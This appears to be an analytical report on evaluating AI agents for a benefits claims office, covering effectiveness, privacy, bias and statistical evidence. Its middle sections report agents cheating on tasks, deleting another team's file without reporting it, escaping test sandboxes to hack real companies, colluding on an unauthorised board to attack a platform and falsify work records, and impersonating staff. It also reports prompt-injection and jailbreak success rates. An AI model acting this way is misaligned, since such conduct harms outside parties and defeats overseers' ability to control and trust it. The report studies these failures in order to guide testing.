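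The trial is small, and Epoch's staff set the standard and judged whether software could replace them. Its scores may understate progress because the team removes tasks that models have mastered. Before the October round, the team dropped a basic chart-making task, which Fable 5.1 usually does acceptably in one try and which Epoch now partly automates.

Larger collections of tasks also show that agents rarely produce finished professional work, though they are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Some failures are easy to overlook. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital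 Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design for which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, although the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. The index's developers built an automated judge to open and inspect the files as a client would, but concluded that they still needed human judges.

Partial scores can greatly overstate how close an agent is to completing whole tasks. In an office-work test from June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had models sort through thousands of disorganised files and reconcile conflicting requests. Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of individual criteria of any model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. For illustration, an agent with an independent 85% chance of meeting each of a task's 20 criteria would meet all 20 only about 4% of the time.

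### When people use the system

A model capable of giving the right answer can still fail to help the person who asks. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. They asked participants to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or see a doctor. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots or any other source they liked.

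Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group without a chatbot. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and their users less than 44.2% of the time. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But more medical knowledge alone could hardly have closed the gap in naming conditions, because the models already named a relevant one nearly every time. The gap arose in the conversations between users and models, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

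The Colorado trial found a similar gap between a capable model and a useful system, although its users were trained adjudicators. A claims office that offers a chatbot to the public would therefore need to test it with claimants as well as staff.

### Resistance to prompt injection

Rabanser and colleagues tested accidental faults, not attacks. The best recent models resist most attempts at prompt injection, but an attacker can try many times. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks, such as an instruction hidden in an employer's letter, are the main concern for a claims office. If the 2.87% failure rate applied independently to each of 24 hostile letters, there would be about an even chance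 that at least one succeeded. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, gave outsiders a way to extract data through this kind of attack without the user doing anything.

A developer's own test covers only the attacks that its staff thought to include. Public competitions add attacks from people who win money for finding new ones. The security company Gray Swan runs such competitions and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At these rates, an attacker making 15 independent attempts would have a 4% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.1 Terra and an 84% chance against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The competitions collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so the rates do not measure prompt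 injection alone.

The average also doesn't show how much attackers differ in skill. In another set of competition figures on the tracker, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at all. A skilled attacker therefore probably succeeds more than 2.8% of the time.

Gray Swan tests indirect prompt injection separately. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant in this test, and that attacks on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". Since 94.3% of 15 is not a whole number, the figure probably means that attackers succeeded in 94.3% of cases when they had up to 15 attempts. If so, and if the attempts were independent, each had about a 17% chance of success.

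### Tests that reached real systems

Agents can also do harm without an attacker if they act on a false assumption about where they are. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #79* that, in the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure test environments and hacked real companies.

Anthropic examined four of its cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The Claude models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They broke into outside systems, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything in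 the four cases.

Correcting the configuration error, which people made, would have prevented these break-ins, but it would not have changed how the models treat evidence that contradicts their instructions. The same weakness could cause harm in a claims office. Suppose staff tell an agent it is working in a training copy of the case system when it is connected to the live one. A dependable agent would notice that real claimants were replying to its letters, and would stop and ask. This ability may be hard to train without side effects, since a model that doubts every such statement might refuse to take part in legitimate tests.

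The largest incident involved OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers.

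Some of those agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that produced information for the others, and together they achieved things that none could have alone. Repeated runs of a single agent, as in the Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues, would not reveal such behaviour.

Other evaluations have had similar problems. Stokel-Walker reported in August 2026 that agents in a British safety evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents from another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data. We can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many comparable tests went as planned.

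### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent might tamper with the program that scores its work, cross a boundary it should respect, or reach the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

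The test has 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. Among the 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from under 1% to nearly two-thirds:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
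| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. The newest Claude and Gemini models cheated at lower rates than their predecessors, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating. The ranking differs from the one for prompt injection, where Gemini models did especially well, so a buyer needs to see both rankings.

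A low rate in these 25 scenarios may not carry over to other work. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in the table, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users about its reward hacking. Mowshowitz finds it very good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's judgement, not a measurement, but automated scoring would tend to miss the failure it describes.

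Cheating also inflates measures of effectiveness. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. When no instruction forbade cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the answers in the test's files. The strictest instruction, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and instructions against cheating sometimes increased it in four models.

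User reports suggest that cheating is only a small part of what goes wrong in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 43% as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 6% as reward hacking. It rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These figures don't measure how often agents fail, because people are more likely to post about dramatic failures and nobody knows how many tasks went well.

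If an office has several agents work on the same cases and check one another to catch cheating, the cheating could spread instead. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

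Having an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat gave little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Failures that spread like this are not independent, so an office can't estimate how often three agents will all be wrong by multiplying their failure rates. The office would also have to keep rejected work out of the record that other agents read.

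## How do current systems treat personal data and different groups of people?

Current AI products still expose personal data, and language models often give different advice when only a person's race, sex or income changes. Both problems vary greatly between models. Tests of assistants that read email and files cover models from mid-2026, but most tests of whether models reproduce training text or show bias in medicine or hiring used models that developers have since replaced.

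### Training text that comes back

The clearest measurements of how much training text products reproduce come from books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four products on 13 books in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original almost exactly and in the right order. Their main runs on the first Harry Potter novel gave these results:

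| Model | Share of the book recovered | Needed a jailbreak | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no | $2 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no | $8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes | $1 |

These are single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. Claude reproduced at least 94% of four books, but most experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. As expected, the method failed on a novel published after the models' training data ended. It still worked on some of the products in December 2025, three months after the team warned the companies. Nobody seems to have published a replication on current models.

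The team mostly chose books that an earlier study had found heavily memorised in another model. Famous books occur many times in training data, while a claimant's letter might occur once. The results therefore don't show how often a product would repeat such a letter, but they do show that refusals and filters did not reliably hold back stored text. A refusal is also weak evidence that a model has stored nothing. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but starting from other chapters could bring out more text.

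In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 apparently reproduced up to 85% to 90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The study used 81 test books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measurement is invalid. It counts matches of only five words, such as "two cups on the table", whereas researchers usually require about 37. It also pools 100 attempts at every excerpt, and the prompts contain detailed plot summaries that may give away the wording.

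Cooper, who also worked on the study of the four products, accepts that some matches ran to hundreds of words and that fine-tuning can bring out text from earlier training. An agency that fine-tunes a model should therefore check for text from that earlier training as well as from its own files. It should count only long matches and also test some text the model cannot have seen.

### Assistants that share too much

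An assistant with access to a mailbox can leak personal data it never memorised. Researchers usually judge such leaks by contextual integrity, a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) explains that every flow of information has a subject, a sender, a recipient, a type of information and a condition under which it moves. The flow violates privacy if it departs from the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. A doctor may tell an adjudicator about a claimant's illness, but the adjudicator may not pass this on to a prospective employer. A list of secret facts is therefore not enough to protect people, because whether a fact may be shared depends on the context.

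Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in 11 simulated applications, including email, calendars and shared documents. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate to send to the hiring manager. The agent finds a background check among the files and includes it, although the manager does not need it. The researchers kept only tasks that an agent could complete without any protected information. They ran each one five times, and another language model judged whether anything had leaked. The table shows seven of the 12 agents:

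| Model and connecting software | Tasks completed | Leaked in the first run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
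| Grok 4.6, OpenAI Agents SDK | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than an office should expect in ordinary work, because the researchers worded the instructions to tempt agents into sharing too much, then kept only the tasks on which a separate agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. But every agent faced the same tasks, so the differences between them are informative. Changing the software around Claude Opus 5 raised its rate by 11 points, another reason to test the whole system, not just the model. The test does not cover the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

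Leaks in the repeated runs also depended heavily on the task. If each run of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had leaked independently with a probability of 32.5%, 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs. The actual figure was 46%, so the same tasks tended to leak again. An office could therefore find many of the leaks by testing its common tasks before using an agent.

Agents were best at protecting data that is conventionally treated as secret. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Bookings and preferences can also be sensitive, since a booking can reveal a visit to a clinic and a dietary preference can reveal a religion.

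An earlier test found an even wider range. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests, again selected to be difficult. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%. Because an agent that refuses to work cannot leak, they also calculated

leakage when the agent attempts the task = overall leakage / (1 − refusal rate)

One model leaked in only 18.8% of cases but refused 41.9%, so it leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted. Three simple countermeasures reduced this measure by 33 to 36 percentage points and also helped agents share the information they were supposed to.

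Privacy and effectiveness sometimes conflict, but they don't have to. *CI-Work*, a test of workplace agents, found that more useful agents often committed more privacy violations. In Goel and Gurevych's tests, however, Claude Opus 4.7 included all the required information in 81.2% of tasks, about the same rate as a Qwen model that leaked information in 97.4% of them.

### What memory adds

Many assistants now store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reveal such facts where they should not, using ten invented users, each with about 147 personal details and 45 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or a bank. Each model answered every task five times. The share of details revealed inappropriately at least once was 14.8% for GPT-4o, 25.1% for GPT-5, 44.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 69.1% for Qwen-3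 32B. GPT-4o revealed fewer details inappropriately than GPT-5, but it also conveyed fewer of the details that recipients needed (44% against 57%).

A small risk per message adds up with use. In the test, GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1% of details after one task and 9.6% after 40. It could usually tell which kind of information a recipient needed, but not which details. For example, it gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the necessary financial details along with 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Telling models to be careful about privacy made them share nearly everything or nearly nothing.

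This evidence has weaknesses. GPT-5 classified which details were proper to share, although it was also one of the models tested. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) adds that many stored memories make sense only in combination, so the test is poorly suited to studying how the way memory is organised affects leaks.

An assistant can also bring up old facts in the wrong conversation with the same user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 200 questions for which some stored memories were irrelevant. In the median model, irrelevant memories distorted at least one of three answers to 53% of the questions. The figure was 4% for GPT-5.2 and 91% for a Qwen3 model. Giving the models only memories that closely resembled the question cut the average rate from 50% to zero, but the models then failed to make full use of relevant memories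 in 97% of cases, up from 20%. A claimant with such an assistant would have to explain the same disability repeatedly.

Checking each stored fact separately can miss secrets that are revealed only when facts are combined. For example, a user might mention an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, while a third contains a directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built 288 such cases and used them to test six memory systems. When answering an ordinary request, a small open model stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, and in 22.9% when given the complete conversations. These were research systems rather than commercial assistants, but the problem could arise in any product that combines old conversations.

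### Identifying people from what they write

Removing names from a text protects its author less than it used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. The agent received a summary of each person's posts, with the links and other direct identifiers removed. It correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could use the same clues, but might need hours per person.

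These users had not tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most people who write under a pseudonym. But Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to other people, which could make the results much less trustworthy in practice. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 pseudonymous writers can be found. The agent would correctly identify about 67 of them, but if it guessed wrong for 7.4% of all the writers, as it did in the test, it would also name the wrong person for about 74.

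To prevent misuse, the researchers did not publish their agent or its exact prompts, which makes it harder for others to repeat the test with newer models. But other work supports the same conclusion. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a well-known set of anonymous film ratings from Netflix. With the least information about each person, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. In another test, agents sometimes linked records to a person without being asked.

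Deleting names may not make a claims office's files safe to share with a software supplier. A job title, a town and the date of a factory closure may be enough to identify someone. Stronger methods rewrite the text to remove such clues, but *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations of these methods assumed the attacker could not search the web.

### Conversations that providers keep

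People also give personal data directly to the companies that run chatbots. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to use people's chats for training by default, and some kept them indefinitely. The study relied on documents, which companies revise often, and could not verify what happened to the data in practice.

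Retained text can later be linked to a person, even after redaction. Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of 125 interviews in which scientists described how they use AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the transcripts of 33 scientists who had discussed past research, and judged that it correctly identified nine of them. They matched transcripts to people by hand, so this number is less certain than the one for Hacker News. These were interviews rather than ordinary chats, but a chat about an illness or being fired can contain equally distinctive details.

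A user may agree to have their data stored for one purpose but object to its use for another. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that European data protection law partly addresses this problem by restricting the use of data for incompatible purposes. But a "purpose" in the law is narrower than a "context" in Nissenbaum's theory, which also includes who receives the information and on what terms.

Deletion needs its own test. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, checks whether an assistant can still recall a fact by asking about it before and after the user requests its deletion. This can catch a failed deletion, but it can't prove that a deletion was complete, because the provider may still hold the conversation in a backup or may already have trained a model on it.

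### Changing one detail about a patient

Medical researchers also test for bias by changing only the group named in a case. The measured effect is

share receiving a recommendation with label A − share receiving it with label B

Because only the label changes, it must have caused any difference beyond random variation. The best-known medical test of this kind is in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, April 2025). According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the team gave nine commercial and open models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 social variations, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs.

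All nine models showed similar patterns. They more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. For LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as for other groups. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified these differences.

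Unnecessary care can harm patients, for example when an invasive procedure injures them or a psychiatric referral delays the right diagnosis. But patients on low incomes may also miss scans that richer patients would get.

The study predates all of today's leading models. Members of the team have since applied similar methods to other conditions. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used simulated gastroenterology cases, and *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 invented cases of dizziness. Neither paper reran the original 1,000 cases. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the researchers also planned to simulate longer consultations and to try models in hospitals, where a doctor might correct a biased suggestion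 or follow it.

Other models have different biases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often but rated women's need for pain medication lower. Baichuan was more likely than the other two to leave ethnic minorities out of invented teaching cases. Bias linked to education was less common. GPT-5.1 showed little bias in the mental health tests, where changing a client's identity hardly affected its ratings.

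### Hiring, dialect and language

In hiring, some models favour women, a group that has often faced discrimination. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with names and identities assigned at random. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off score, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

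A test of race alone could miss such a pattern, because if Black women gained two points and Black men lost two, the average effect of being Black would be zero. The differences are small for one applicant, but an employer that screens 100,000 people could wrongly reject or favour thousands. All five models are now old, and their results are weak evidence of how a current agent would handle a whole recruitment process.

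Language models may also show less bias when a group is named than when a person writes in that group's dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on texts in African American English and versions with the same meaning in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the models' associations were much more positive. Training a model to avoid offensive statements about a group may therefore leave its judgements of that group's speech unchanged.

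Bias also occurs in languages other than English. Besides the Chinese study, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of research on older models, cites similar problems in Spanish. Unequal service between languages is a separate problem from bias within one. To measure it, a tester would put the same cases to the system in each language and compare how often it answers correctly. A claims office should use text written by real claimants for this test, because a polished translation lacks the errors and borrowed words that may confuse a model.

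### What changing one detail misses

A model can ignore group labels and still serve one group worse. Suppose a model recognises a heart attack only if the patient reports chest pain, and 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women with heart attacks report it. The model misses 20 men and 40 women. If a tester changes "man" to "woman" in every file, the symptoms and the model's answers stay the same, so the measured bias is zero.

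The method can also produce false positives, because some differences between groups are justified, as with the question about religious accommodation. Testers have to run each version several times to separate the effect of the label from chance.

A hospital has to compare outcomes for real men and women to find the problem with the heart attacks. Most hospitals record sex, but a claims office may have no record of race, religion or disability. Privacy rules restrict the collection of such data because a leak can do great harm, so fairness and privacy conflict before anyone has trained or changed a model.

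### Measuring bias without collecting everyone's data

Suppose a claims office approves 60% of valid claims from group A and 40% from group B, and the groups are the same size. The true gap is 20 points, but the office doesn't know who belongs to which group. It has three main options, each with its own error.

One is to estimate group membership from other data. In the United States, lenders and regulators have estimated race from surnames and addresses. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the outcome,

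measured gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of people labelled A who really belong to A, and b is the same for B. If both are 80%, the office measures a gap of only 12 points.

If the mistakes are related to the outcome, the estimate can be too high. Say that half of group B live in mostly-B neighbourhoods, where the office approves 30% of claims, and half live elsewhere, where it approves 50%. An estimate based on address counts only the first half as B and the other half as A. The measured approval rates are then 30% for B and about 57% for A, a gap of about 27 points. Estimates also work badly for religion and health, which a surname or address may not reveal. A language model might infer them from claimants' letters, but this would be the same intrusion that makes pseudonymous writers identifiable.

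A second option is for a trusted third party, such as a statistics office, to hold the group data. The claims office sends it the decisions and receives only totals. Some records will fail to match, perhaps more often for people who have recently moved or who have changed their name. The third party may also add noise to the totals, as in differential privacy, so that nobody can work out one person's group by comparing two successive reports. Noise that changes a count by five people moves the approval rate of a group of 5,000 by 0.1 percentage points but that of a group of 50 by ten, so the results are least reliable for the smallest groups, which may need the test most.

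The office could also ask claimants to disclose their group voluntarily. This gives accurate labels for those who answer, but those people may not be typical. Suppose the office approved 400 of group B's 1,000 valid claims. If 60% of the approved claimants answer and only 30% of the rejected claimants do, the replies come from 240 approved and 180 rejected claimants, an apparent approval rate of 57%. If people in group A answer equally often whatever the result, their rate stays at 60%, and the gap appears to be only three points. Asking before the decision prevents the result from affecting who answers, though people with difficult cases may still be more reluctant to answer.

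The office can use one option to correct another. It can check how often its estimates are right against a small voluntary sample. If a and b are both 80%, it can divide the measured 12 points by 0.6 to recover the true gap of 20, provided that the volunteers are typical and the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome. It would then hold sensitive data on a few hundred people instead of everyone. Its assistant still shouldn't have access to that file, since agents with access to shared documents have passed on background checks that nobody asked for.

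## How much evidence would show that a system meets all four requirements?

To show that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 representative trials without a single failure. Covering several groups of people takes far more trials. Even then, good scores on each requirement separately don't show that a system meets all four at once. Proofs can replace some of this testing, but only for narrow properties, such as resistance to small changes in an image or a limit on the influence of one training record. Fairness and effectiveness depend on real people and outcomes, so they need tests.

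### What a proof can cover

A test can show only that particular attacks failed. Randomised smoothing provides a proof that covers every attack up to a certain size, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly what that size is. The method makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy. A classifier labels all the copies, and the label with the most votes becomes the answer. If one label would receive at least a share p of the votes, and p is more than half, then no change smaller than R can alter the answer:

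R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. With σ of 0.5 and a 99% vote, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is about 1.16. An attacker could change 100 pixel values by 29 levels each, on a scale of 0 to 255, without altering the answer.

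The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced this vote. Altering the image moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The worst classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to that movement, with 1% of the cloud beyond it. The boundary then lies 2.33 standard deviations, or a distance of 1.16, from the original image. Most copies stay on the original side until the attacker has moved the centre that far.

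Nobody can calculate the exact vote for a neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample. If 990 of 1,000 copies get the same label, we can be 95% confident only that the true share is above about 98.3%, which reduces R to 1.06. Noise also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images, and could certify correct answers against changes of up to 0.5 for 49% of all images. For changes of up to 2, the classifier was right on 57% of unaltered images, and they could certify correct answers for 19%. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so if the classifier misreads a scanned form, smoothing can certify the misreading.

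Such proofs do not yet cover the meaning of free text, because no simple measure of distance between texts matches how much their meanings differ. Adding the word "not" to a claimant's statement can reverse its meaning, while rewriting the whole statement may leave its meaning intact. A proof could cover a fixed list of edits, such as exchanging certain synonyms, but an attacker could make edits that aren't on the list. Smoothing also needs a small set of possible answers to vote on. It could work for a filter that labels requests harmful or harmless, but 1,000 drafts of a letter might all be worded differently, so none would win a majority.

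### Auditing a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy also comes with a proof, but it covers the training procedure only as its designers described it. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that mistakes in the analysis or the software can make the stated limit on ε false. A privacy audit looks for such mistakes by attacking the trained model. The proof gives an upper limit on ε and the audit gives a lower limit, so a lower limit above the upper one points to such a mistake.

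Older audits had to train a model many times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, devised a method that needs only one run because it tests many records at once. Suppose that the auditor tosses a coin for each of 100 test records to decide whether to include it in training, then uses the finished model to guess which ones went in. If δ is zero, the probability that a guess is right is at most

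e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

Suppose each of 100 records has an even chance of being included in the training data, and an auditor guesses which ones were. If training is differentially private with ε = 1, the auditor's expected success rate is at most 73%. If the auditor guesses 90 of the 100 correctly, the true success rate is above 83.6% with 95% confidence, so ε must be at least ln(0.836 / 0.164), or about 1.6. A developer who had promised ε = 1 would have to look for the error.

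A low audit result is much less informative. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would prove only that ε is at least 3.5, however much the model leaks. *UniAud* (2025) attributes this cap to the limited number of observations. A low result may also reflect a weak attack. In *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), a better attack on image classifiers raised the lower limit on ε by up to three times in some cases. Single-run audits may also underestimate ε for some training procedures, however many records they use. An audit can therefore help a buyer check the developer's proof, but it can't replace that proof.

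### How many clean trials?

Most other requirements have no proof, so the evidence consists of trials. Suppose that a system fails in a share p of cases and that the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

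p ≈ 3 / n

A system that completes 300 trials without a failure shows, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure. A perfect score on the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used would show only that the failure rate on such tasks is below about 11%.

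If an agency wants this evidence for each of eight groups of claimants, it needs 240,000 clean trials. But each of the eight limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be about a third. To keep that chance to 5%, the agency can allow each limit only a 0.05 / 8 = 0.625% chance of being wrong. Since ln(0.00625) is about −5.075, each group then needs about 50,750 clean trials, or 406,000 in total.

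A system has to be much better than the required standard to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 100,000 cases, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure but only a 2% chance of completing 406,000. The agency can permit some failures if it runs more trials. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed for a single group from 30,000 to about 47,000.

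Someone also has to decide whether each answer was a failure. At five minutes per answer, 406,000 answers would take one person about 19 years of full-time work. An automated judge is faster, but if it wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 good answers, it will produce about 400 false alarms for people to check. Repeating a small set of tasks doesn't solve the problem, because a tester who runs 100 tasks 300 times each gets 30,000 results that cover only 100 tasks.

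Testing a requirement about averages takes fewer cases than testing one about rare failures, such as revealing a stranger's diagnosis. When approval rates are around 60%, measuring the gap between two groups to within two percentage points takes about 4,600 people per group. If an assistant raises the share of correct decisions from 80% to 85%, a randomised trial with about 900 cases in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

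### All four on the same cases

Suppose that a system meets each of the four requirements in 95% of cases. If all the failures occur in the same cases, the system meets all four in 95%. If no two failures ever coincide, it meets all four in only 80%. In general,

1 − sum of the four failure rates ≤ share meeting all four ≤ lowest of the four scores

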